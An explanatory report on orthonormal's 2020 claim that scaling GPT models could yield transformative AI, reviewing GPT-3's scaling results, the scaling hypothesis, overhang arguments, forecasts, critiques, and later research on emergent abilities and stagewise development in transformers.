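# orthonormal's "Developmental Stages of GPTs": the 2020 claim that scaling could lead to transformative AI

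## What the post claimed, and why GPT-3 prompted it

"Developmental Stages of GPTs" is a 2020 post by orthonormal, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. orthonormal wrote it after OpenAI published GPT-3, the third in its GPT series of language models, in May 2020. In the post, orthonormal claimed that later, larger models of the same kind might become *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, without another fundamental idea about how to build a mind.

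Another LessWrong user, asking the forum for forecasts in *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, quoted orthonormal as saying that we might need "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" and that "basically, GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it". ("GPT-N" stands for any hypothetical later, larger model in the series.) This report takes orthonormal's wording from that question and does not cover the comments under the original post. The same user also cited Andy Jones's argument that AI was in an *overhang*, a period when somebody could build a much stronger system but nobody has yet tried.

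### Next-word prediction

A GPT model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce writing, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model gets this ability in *pretraining*. Developers run a very large collection of text through it, and an algorithm keeps adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next receives a higher probability. The usual score is the loss:

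loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. A lower value means better predictions. Any grammar, geography or arithmetic the model learns comes from training to predict text, where such knowledge helps, rather than from someone programming it in.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, estimates the arithmetic used in training by counting one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token processed, then tripling the figure to include the step that adjusts the parameters. That makes six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.14 × 10²³ operations. This is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day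 is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design, a neural network called a transformer, and changed only how some of its layers use earlier tokens. GPT-3's new abilities were therefore attributed mostly to size and data. Participants in a workshop on the model "found it remarkable that such capabilities emerge merely from scaling", according to the workshop's report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

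GPT-3's new ability to do tasks from a prompt drew the most attention. Until then, the standard way to get a language model to answer trivia questions or translate was *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on thousands of examples of the task, changing its parameters. With GPT-3, the user could write an instruction, usually with some worked examples, and the model would continue the text without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues distinguish zero-shot prompts (an instruction alone), one-shot prompts (one example) and few-shot prompts (typically 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens the model can take in at once). They call doing tasks this way in-context learning, though they leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining.

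GPT-2 could do a little of this, but poorly. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, while GPT-3 scored 14.6% with only an instruction and 29.9% with examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes the behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

A better test of size than GPT-2 against GPT-3 is the family of eight models that OpenAI trained for the same paper, from 125 million parameters up to the full 175 billion, all on 300 billion tokens. The appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives every task at every size. These are some of the few-shot scores, in percent correct:

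| Task | 125M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 6.96 | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.00 | 4.50 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 8.40 | 80.4 |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

As the GPT-3 models got larger, their general knowledge improved steadily. Their accuracy on three-digit addition stayed near zero up to 13 billion parameters, but above that size they got most problems right. They barely improved at recognizing words spelled backwards, so making a model larger did not guarantee improvement on every skill.

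GPT-3's addition scores do not seem to come from memorization. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, and the model's wrong answers often contained mistakes people make when working out a sum, such as forgetting to carry.

The addition scores climb sharply between the models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, but the table has no model within that thirteenfold gap, so the climb could have been gradual. The scoring also gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. The loss showed no jump. Brown and colleagues found that it kept falling along a power law for two orders of magnitude beyond the range of earlier work, which means that each time the computation was multiplied by a given factor, the loss fell by about the same proportion. Because prediction improved smoothly while at least some abilities appeared abruptly,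 it was attractive to theorize that GPTs develop in stages, as a child does.

Few people in the field took the results that way at the time. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay written two years later, describes "much scoffing" at how much it cost to train such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks.

### Three claims in one

The post's title and the two quotations contain three separate claims, and they can come apart.

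The title suggests that models, like children, reach levels of ability in a regular order as they grow. Neither quotation names a particular stage. Evidence against the idea of stages would be families of models that gained the same abilities in different orders, or abilities that all grew so evenly that any boundary between levels was arbitrary. A weaker version of the idea would survive some of this evidence. OpenAI's models did learn two-digit addition before three-digit addition, but models nearly always learn harder versions of a task later, and a theory of stages should predict something less obvious.

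The post also claims that scaling could carry models through these stages to transformative AI with "zero more cognitive breakthroughs." This does not follow from the stages being orderly. A child's development is orderly but levels off, and a series of text predictors might pass one stage after another and end up as fluent, well-informed assistants that cannot run a laboratory or a company. Scaling could also be enough without any stages, if abilities rose steadily. It would count against the claim if a long run of larger models kept getting better at prediction while their useful abilities stalled, or if transformative AI arrived only after somebody had a new idea.

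That last test is hard to apply because the quotations do not define a breakthrough. A new kind of training added on top of pretraining falls somewhere between a faster chip, which is surely not a breakthrough, and a new theory of learning, which surely is. Two people who agree on every fact could disagree about orthonormal's claim because they classify such training differently. The meaning of "transformative AI" also varies. *Engaging Seriously with Short Timelines*, another LessWrong post, uses the term for AI that will "rapidly accelerate economic and technological progress", and a system could plausibly do that for some years before anyone would compare it to the Industrial Revolution.

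The phrase "GPT-6 or GPT-7" adds a claim about how far scaling would have to go. Scaling might be enough but still require ten more generations, or more computation than the world can supply. How bold the claim is depends on how much larger each generation is. If every step repeated the 117-fold jump in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3, GPT-6, three steps on, would have about 1.6 million times GPT-3's parameters. One 2020 estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, so at the same prices and with the same amount of training text, GPT-6 would cost about $8 trillion. With tenfold steps it would cost $5 billion, which a large company could pay. The claim therefore needs either modest steps or much cheaper computation, and the models OpenAI later named GPT-4 to GPT-6 need not match the sizes anyone imagined in 2020. The natural evidence against the claim would be a model several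 large steps beyond GPT-3 whose economic effect was nowhere near the required scale.

orthonormal qualified all of this with "might", so a failure at GPT-7 would not strictly refute the claim. It is fairer to treat the claim as one that deserved a substantial probability in 2020 and ask whether events since then have made that look reasonable.

### Gwern Branwen's scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen (2020) also read GPT-3 this way and made the fullest case for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay dated 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, and later extended. The *scaling hypothesis* is the view that applying more computing power, data and parameters to known methods will produce general intelligence. In what Branwen calls the strong form, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because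 it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. In the weak form, which Branwen attributes to the AI company DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and each piece then scales.

"Zero more cognitive breakthroughs" clearly belongs with the strong form. What Branwen contributes is a mechanism, a reason why getting better at prediction should force a model to acquire deeper abilities. The argument follows a model through training and measures its error in bits per character:

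- A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings that down to about 5.
- Learning which words exist, along with punctuation and plurals, gets it to 3 or 4, and learning which words keep company with which gets it below 3.
- At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few sentences at a time, before the text contradicts itself.
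- People doing the same task reach about 0.7.

The gains shrink as a model learns harder things. A model that always matched "she" to a woman's name would beat one that guessed between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference. Branwen argues that the remaining gap between the model's score and the human score comes from things like causes, physical common sense and other people's intentions, so a model can close it only by learning to reason about them.

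This resembles a sequence of stages, but it describes the order in which one model learns during training, whereas the title of orthonormal's post refers to differences between successive GPTs. The two are consistent if a larger model gets further down the same list, which is a natural but additional assumption.

Branwen acknowledged the argument's weak points. It shows that a perfect predictor of human text would have to understand a great deal, but it leaves open whether any feasible model could get close to perfect. There might not be enough text for models to distinguish the subtle lessons from noise. Models might also keep absorbing facts without learning to abstract, or the curves might flatten. The curves had not flattened up to GPT-3's size, and its arithmetic is some evidence that it did more than store facts, but GPT-3 provided no evidence about whether there is enough text.

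The two writers also differed in substance. Branwen called GPT-3's design "magnificently obsolete" and imagined successors that also trained on video and images and learned by acting on thousands of tasks. Branwen therefore saw language models as "not the whole picture, but a big part". Orthonormal's claim was about the GPT series itself. It is closer to a statement by the LessWrong user lennart, quoted in *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, that "we only need to scale a specific architecture" to get transformative or superhuman capabilities.

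Branwen also declined to name a generation. The power law from the GPT-3 paper, with C for training computation in petaflop/s-days, is

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

which gives about 1.73 for GPT-3 and about 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the computation. Branwen worked out both figures, asked what such a model would be able to do, and answered "I don't know." The formula predicts a loss for a GPT-6 of any stated size, provided the curve holds, but in 2020 nobody had a second formula to turn that loss into a list of abilities, let alone into economic growth. Orthonormal's "GPT-6 or GPT-7" was a judgment about that missing step.

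## How other writers replied between 2020 and 2022

Two LessWrong posts from the summer of 2020 quoted orthonormal and discussed how soon the claim might come true. Other writers argued about scaling in general without mentioning orthonormal, but their objections are relevant to "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" because each concerned something that larger GPTs might never learn to do.

### Andy Jones and the overhang

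Andy Jones's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) started from orthonormal's remark that the post's thesis "at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". The remark makes sense if companies begin scaling early, since they would use new hardware as it arrived and leave no large stock of unused computing power for whoever first noticed that scaling works. Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, thought the stock already existed. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computation, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

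Jones used two prices for a petaflop/s-day. The higher, about $1,000, comes from taking NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre chip that cost $10,000 and did 30 trillion operations per second, and spreading its price over a year. The lower comes from a gaming card that cost a tenth as much and could do about 125 trillion operations per second of the kind neural networks need, which works out at about $25. Jones treated $25 as a lower bound and suspected that other bottlenecks stopped anyone reaching it, or somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. Multiplying both prices by GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days gives these costs:

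| Computation compared with GPT-3 | Cost at $1,000 | Cost at $25 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times | $3.6 billion | $91 million |
| 1,000,000 times | $3.6 trillion | $91 billion |

Even $364 million is less than half a percent of what the three companies spent in a year.

Jones did not expect a shortage of text to limit scaling. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. Running costs also looked tolerable, at perhaps $2 per page of output for a model 1,000 times larger. Other limits seemed harder to remove within months. Processing longer texts would take much more computation, which grows with the square of the text's length in GPT-3's design. Connecting 500,000 chips would also pose different problems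 from connecting 500. If several companies each attempted a hundredfold increase, they could use up NVIDIA's supply of data-centre chips.

OpenAI's own researchers also expected the scaling trend to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. That would have stopped the whole programme, but Jones gave only a weak answer to it. He wondered whether the researchers had got this result because they studied short sequences, but thought it more likely that he had misunderstood something.

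These calculations show that a company could afford a much larger GPT, but not that the model would be transformative, which Jones's own definition of an overhang requires. Jones said only that if a model 1,000 times larger were obviously better than people at a wide range of economic work, investors would pay for still larger ones. If it were not, progress would slow down and the world would have "something that's merely HyperGoogle".

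One reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked why Google had not already trained such a model, since its researchers invented the transformer. Gwern Branwen replied that Google's research group was too focused on products and that DeepMind expected to build a mind piece by piece. He said OpenAI had far less money and staff, so it had to bet on an idea its rivals rejected. Two years later, someone replied in the same thread that both Google groups had "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020".

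Nine months after publishing the post, Jones called it "shrill". Nobody had announced a project with close to 100 times GPT-3's computation, and Jones now thought one very unlikely within an 18-month window, though he still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase. He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he did, but he had dropped everything to move into AI safety and knew of nobody else who had. He still believed that AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but the people with the budgets had proved harder to convince than he expected. The nine months without such a project are evidence against the timing Jones forecast, but not against the claim that companies could have built a much larger model.

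### Putting dates on the claim

The post *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?* asked readers to assume that orthonormal and Jones were both right, and to name the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of transformative AI.

The user human_generated_text answered 2021, 2022 and 2025. In the middle scenario, Google sells access to a model 100 times larger by the end of 2020, and governments join the race with spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. One country or laboratory then secretly uses a GPT-5-sized model to help design the next one, and in 2022 it has a system that people in 2020 would have called GPT-6 and considered transformative.

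Another user answered 2024, 2030 and 2040. In this user's scenario, software takes over call-centre work by the end of 2023, a model with 100 trillion parameters writes new mathematical proofs in 2024, and the world economy is growing by 30% to 40% a year by about 2030. The user also allowed for architectures other than the transformer, so the forecast is easier to satisfy than orthonormal's claim about GPTs.

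A third participant objected that 90% by 2025 left less than 10% for everything that could go wrong. Transformative AI might need ten more orders of magnitude of computation instead of three, or better training environments. Engineers might get stuck, chip factories might fall short, or there might be a war. The critic gave these possibilities a combined probability of at least 50%, and was only about 50% confident in the scaling hypothesis itself. human_generated_text replied that the 90% was conditional on both of the question's assumptions.

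Put the two numbers together and the forecast looks much less startling. If there is a 50% chance that scaling works, and a 90% chance of transformative AI before 2025 if it does, the overall chance is

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

or 45%, provided no other route to transformative AI contributes. Even that is generous, because the 90% also assumed a hundredfold larger model within months. Give that assumption an even chance, independent of the other, and the result falls to 22.5%.

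The critic had spoken of three orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and GPT-6, but human_generated_text pointed out that three generations, each 100 to 1,000 times larger than the last, make six to nine. Six orders of magnitude is the last row of the table above, where the bill is $3.6 trillion at the higher price. human_generated_text expected better chips and more efficient training to help close the gap, and with a bill that large, they would have had to close most of it.

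### Reasoning as a possible roadblock

Jones and the forecasters said little about why a larger GPT should be able to think. A LessWrong commenter gave one reason in a discussion of GPT-3 and Image GPT, an OpenAI model that uses the same architecture to predict pixels. The commenter defined a *roadblock* as something researchers cannot overcome by adjusting and recombining existing methods and adding orders of magnitude more computation and data. People had proposed many roadblocks, and some had turned out not to be roadblocks at all. For example, hidden information in games was considered one until AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play StarCraft II and Dota 2, handled it using familiar ideas and a great deal of computation. The commenter took the GPTs as similar evidence about reasoning and common sense. GPT-3 had some common sense, less than a person but more than the smaller models.

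This is fairly weak evidence, since an ability that has improved with size so far may still level off. The commenter admitted having no clear idea what people meant by calling reasoning a roadblock, and later in the exchange called the original claim "too confident".

Another participant cited a list of abilities that AI still lacked, drawn from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and asked whether GPT-3 had now achieved one of them, language comprehension. The others were cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own mental activity.

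### Steven Byrnes on new concepts and fixed layers

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes (2020) doubted that a GPT could do something close to accumulating knowledge and managing its own thinking. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Byrnes had "very low confidence" in his doubts and almost deleted the post instead of publishing it.

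Byrnes started from a theory of how people understand things. In this theory, the brain holds many generative models, small internal models that predict what the senses will receive, and searches for the combination that best fits the situation. For example, someone looking at a photograph of a camouflaged animal may see nothing at first, then suddenly find it after staring for a while. Byrnes suspected that GPT-3 had learned to imitate this search, and did so well as long as the subject stayed near its training text.

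Byrnes thought the imitation would learn slowly. His example was quantum capacitance, a concept from physics. He thought a GPT could use the term properly after training on many texts that used it, but he doubted that training on one good explanation would be enough, and he doubted even more that a GPT could invent the concept. He agreed that a model adapts quickly to a prompt, but the prompt doesn't change its parameters, and he thought this kind of adaptation could take it only "a couple steps" beyond the ideas people already use.

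His other main objection was that a transformer can't keep thinking about a hard problem as a person can. It passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and then must make its prediction. In his view, the model has in effect learned to imitate the first tenth of a second of human thought and can never get to the rest.

A reader pointed out to Byrnes that GPT-3 sometimes answered a question correctly if the prompt encouraged it to talk the problem through first. Byrnes conceded the point "to some extent", but suggested that the model might use 30 layers just to recover the idea it had written down, leaving too few to build on it. When the reader asked about the other 66 layers, and about future models with more, Byrnes agreed that more layers would allow more steps but still thought there was some limit. He gave the example of inventing a gadget, which might take 500 insights,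 many of which depend on earlier ones.

The reader's point seriously weakens the argument about layers. The limit of 96 layers applies to each token, so a model that writes out its working goes through all 96 again for every token it adds. Developers later trained models to do this at length. Byrnes's answer changes his claim from one about a fixed limit to one about efficiency. His argument about new concepts holds up better, because writing out its working doesn't change a model's parameters.

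In 2023 Byrnes added a notice telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with "all or even most" of the post, but he has kept its conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1*, online by September 2025, he wrote that most safety researchers expected language models to scale to superintelligence and that he did not. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from 2026, he returns to learning that continues after training and argues that a model cannot acquire it by imitating people. In a note added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he called the word "plateau" a poor choice. He compared language models to a chess engine taking a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, where it can score no more than about 50% however good it gets at chess.

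### nostalgebraist on getting better without getting smarter

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted more of the case for scaling than Byrnes did. The essay, an unfinished draft from July 2021 that nostalgebraist published that November, breaks the case into four steps:

1. More computation and data will keep reducing the loss.
2. The loss could keep falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
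3. A model that reached that point would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. The loss falls fast enough, and brings enough intelligence with it, to matter at scales people can afford.

nostalgebraist agreed with the first three and rejected the fourth, which is the one orthonormal needed in order to name GPT-6 or GPT-7. The main evidence for it was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought people had measured this badly. A prompt tests whether a model can do a task and also whether it can guess which task the user has in mind. Larger models improve at both, and people credit the whole gain to the task.

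There is good evidence that a poor prompt can hide an ability the model has. The researcher janus, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, reported asking GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like Python documentation. That last prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must have had the ability already.

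nostalgebraist also noted that BERT-Large, a transformer about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the same tasks after fine-tuning. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores suggested, or all that extra size had bought very little. "No one knows" which, the draft says, but by November nostalgebraist had corrected this. A paper from March 2021 had described a better way of drawing out what GPT models could do, which made them competitive with BERT models of similar size, though nostalgebraist knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

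The essay also directly challenges the idea of developmental stages. nostalgebraist wrote that people expect intelligence to arrive in jumps because children fail to understand something and then understand it a year or two later. Training pushes a language model to improve wherever its predictions are worst, so it becomes passable at nearly everything early on and then improves a little at a time. OpenAI researchers had reported that a small model identified every president of the United States as George Washington, and that only models with about 3 billion parameters got the order right. nostalgebraist gave smaller models a list of presidents with their dates and found that the right answer was often among their top ten guesses.

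On this view, future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work, and people would make wonderful things with them, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. nostalgebraist knew of one exception to gradual improvement, GPT-3's arithmetic. In November, nostalgebraist added early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, where performance on some tasks jumped suddenly.

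janus had an explanation for such jumps that needs no sudden change inside the model. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. The chance of finishing, for three levels of accuracy per step, is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003  0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37  0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

On a long task, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step is useless, while one that is right 99.9% of the time usually finishes. nostalgebraist had not considered this argument before and thought it might explain the arithmetic. It would not apply to everything, because an odd word rarely ruins ordinary writing. But much valuable work is a long chain of steps, so small improvements could have large economic effects, and calling them "banal" may understate their importance.

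### Interpolation and the search for rules

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a post online by January 2022, is more pessimistic about what the models learn. It argues that neural networks mostly *interpolate*, filling in gaps between examples they have seen, and rarely find a rule that holds beyond them. For example, a person who recognises the formula y = x² from one stretch of the curve can continue it forever. A network trained on points from that stretch will fit it closely but go wrong outside it, however many parameters the network has.

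Science depends on rules of the second kind. Galileo noticed that a pendulum's swing time depends on its length, not on the weight attached. The writer found it hard to believe that a GPT-N could read about pendulums, find such a rule and apply it consistently. GPT-3 scored 35% on multiple-choice questions in conceptual physics, where guessing would give 25%.

The writer allowed one exception, *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training examples eventually learns the exact rule with further training. Researchers had seen small transformers do this with simple arithmetic. The writer expected it to be rare, partly because of an experiment by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. They built a network that could represent the rules exactly and trained it on more than a million examples. It failed to learn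 to predict even two steps ahead until they gave it many more parameters than the task strictly required.

That result shows that training can miss a rule the network is able to represent, but extra size helped, as a believer in scaling would hope.

Some readers of *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* objected to the word "interpolate". They argued that the space of possible texts is so vast that no training set comes near to filling it, so a model cannot literally be filling gaps between neighbouring examples. If it interpolates in some more abstract space it has learned, it is unclear what that prevents it from doing. This seems right, and it leaves the pendulum as the better challenge, because that challenge specifies a particular achievement and doesn't depend on a theory of how networks work. Other readers objected that standard training methods do favour simpler solutions, which makes finding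 a true rule less of a fluke. In response, the writer crossed out a claim about which solutions training prefers and admitted to having confused grokking, which happens during one model's training, with jumps between models of different sizes.

The post also makes a commercial argument. The writer had searched for a company profiting from GPT-3 and found none. For the next year, the writer expected somewhat better video-game characters, summaries and translations, along with better code completion. The writer also suspected that a completely different architecture would soon replace transformers.

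## Whether abilities arrived in stages as models grew

By 2022, researchers had several families of large models to compare, so they could begin to check whether abilities arrive suddenly or, as nostalgebraist thought, a little at a time. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted test scores for GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla against the computation that went into training. An ability counted as emergent if the score stayed close to random guessing up to some point and then rose well above it. These are some of the points at which they saw a rise:

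| Test | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13B | 2 × 10²² |
| The same | LaMDA | 68B | 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70B | 5 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280B | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM | 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Chinchilla could answer MMLU questions with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so abilities don't appear at a fixed model size. The MMLU thresholds are more consistent when measured in training computation, but LaMDA needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 to do arithmetic. Wei and colleagues warned that better data or training could lower any of these thresholds. Their definition of emergent abilities is also weaker than a theory of stages, because it doesn't require abilities to appear in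 a regular order.

The last row is good evidence for orthonormal because, at least on Word in Context, a larger model succeeded where a new idea had seemed necessary. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was to blame. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version also failed, but its 540-billion-parameter version beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

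### How a score can create a jump

janus's argument about long tasks applies to short ones too. If an answer takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰, while the average number of wrong steps is 10 × (1 − p):

| Accuracy per step | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
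| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A large improvement per step, from 50% to 70%, hardly changes the middle column, but a smaller one, from 80% to 95%, lifts success from 11% to 60%.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this argument into a general objection to emergence and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the scores improved smoothly with size. When they marked whole answers right or wrong but asked many more questions, even the small models were right slightly more often than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on the BIG-Bench tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

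The same formula gives a rough check on GPT-3's three-digit addition. If every answer had three digits, the published scores would mean that the models with 1.3, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters got about 18%, 21%, 44% and 93% of the digits right. This rise is much more gradual than the one from 0.55% to 80.4% in whole answers, but it is still uneven. Accuracy per digit barely changes between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, then roughly doubles between 6.7 and 13 billion. The calculation is weak evidence because the digits are not really independent, as the formula assumes, but it suggests that marking whole answers right or wrong explains a good part of the jump, though perhaps not all of it.

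Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey they have since revised, thought that Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed too much. They found it strange to measure arithmetic by counting wrong digits, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also pointed out that the curves in the test with extra questions look smooth partly because the vertical axis is logarithmic. On some tasks, accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100%.

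Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the answer is a single choice and there are no per-step probabilities to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these tests have their own threshold, because a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. They rescored LaMDA on several such tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues used the same score on MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, but the jumps remained.

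### Luck in training

These results may conflict because researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They taught the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks did well, others failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size.

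If 30%, 60% and 90% of training runs succeed at three increasing model sizes, a laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 25% chance of seeing two failures and then a success, and a 38% chance of seeing one failure and then two successes. It would report a threshold in both cases, even though the chance of success rose steadily with size.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. They found something similar in real language models when they reset the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one of which never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters learned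 it. This jump was more in following a format than in knowledge, so a jump in MMLU scores may not reflect a similar gain in knowledge.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models as the change happened. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all those with at least 160 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each model that learned it, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies.

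At that moment, several of the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens it uses, had changed from weighting all of those tokens about equally to focusing on the relevant ones. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, and it could then do most of what the later version could. This is much better evidence of a real change than a curve on a chart. But the tasks are very simple, and the largest of these models has about 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3.

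Abilities appear to improve more smoothly when many models are compared. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two public collections, one of 1,186 models and one of 4,569, scored on twelve benchmarks. None of the benchmarks showed a sharp threshold. But the collections mix models from many developers, and if each family's scores jump at a different size, the average will still be smooth.

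By 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, attributes many reported jumps to the way ability was scored. But it treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump persists when the scoring method, test questions and prompt are changed, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. For orthonormal's idea, this means that a new GPT could quite suddenly have an ability its predecessor lacked, even though nothing special happens at that size.

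### Stages inside one training run

The clearest sequence of stages comes from following a single small model through its training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They tracked the *local learning coefficient*, which is lower when there are more ways to change a model's parameters slightly without affecting its loss. Wherever the curve of this number went flat, they marked the end of a stage. They got five stages without having decided in advance which abilities to look for, and then checked what the model had learned in each:

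- Up to step 900, it learned which token tends to follow the current one.
- By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens and had begun to use their positions.
- Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it built an *induction circuit*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. The model began to learn from its context at this point.
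- In the fifth stage, they found no significant change.

The order makes sense, because the later skills build on parts that the model formed earlier. Similar divisions appeared with other seeds, but Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that every transformer develops this way. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that a model of similar size changed suddenly from producing fragments to whole words early in training. That study covered only one model, trained on a small collection of Shakespeare.

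These are stages in the training of a single network. OpenAI trained GPT-3 from scratch rather than building on GPT-2, so it had to learn about common word pairs all over again. A sequence of separate, fully trained GPTs could show the same stages only if the smaller ones stopped partway through the stages that the larger ones complete.

There is some evidence that abilities arrive in stages as models grow. Hoogland and colleagues note that earlier researchers found a similar progression when they compared fully trained models of different depths. Models with no attention layers learned word pairs, and one-layer models learned slightly longer patterns. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU and school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain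 value, which was about the same for all three sizes, and then they improved. A small model trained for longer would therefore be at the same stage as a large one trained for less if they had the same loss.

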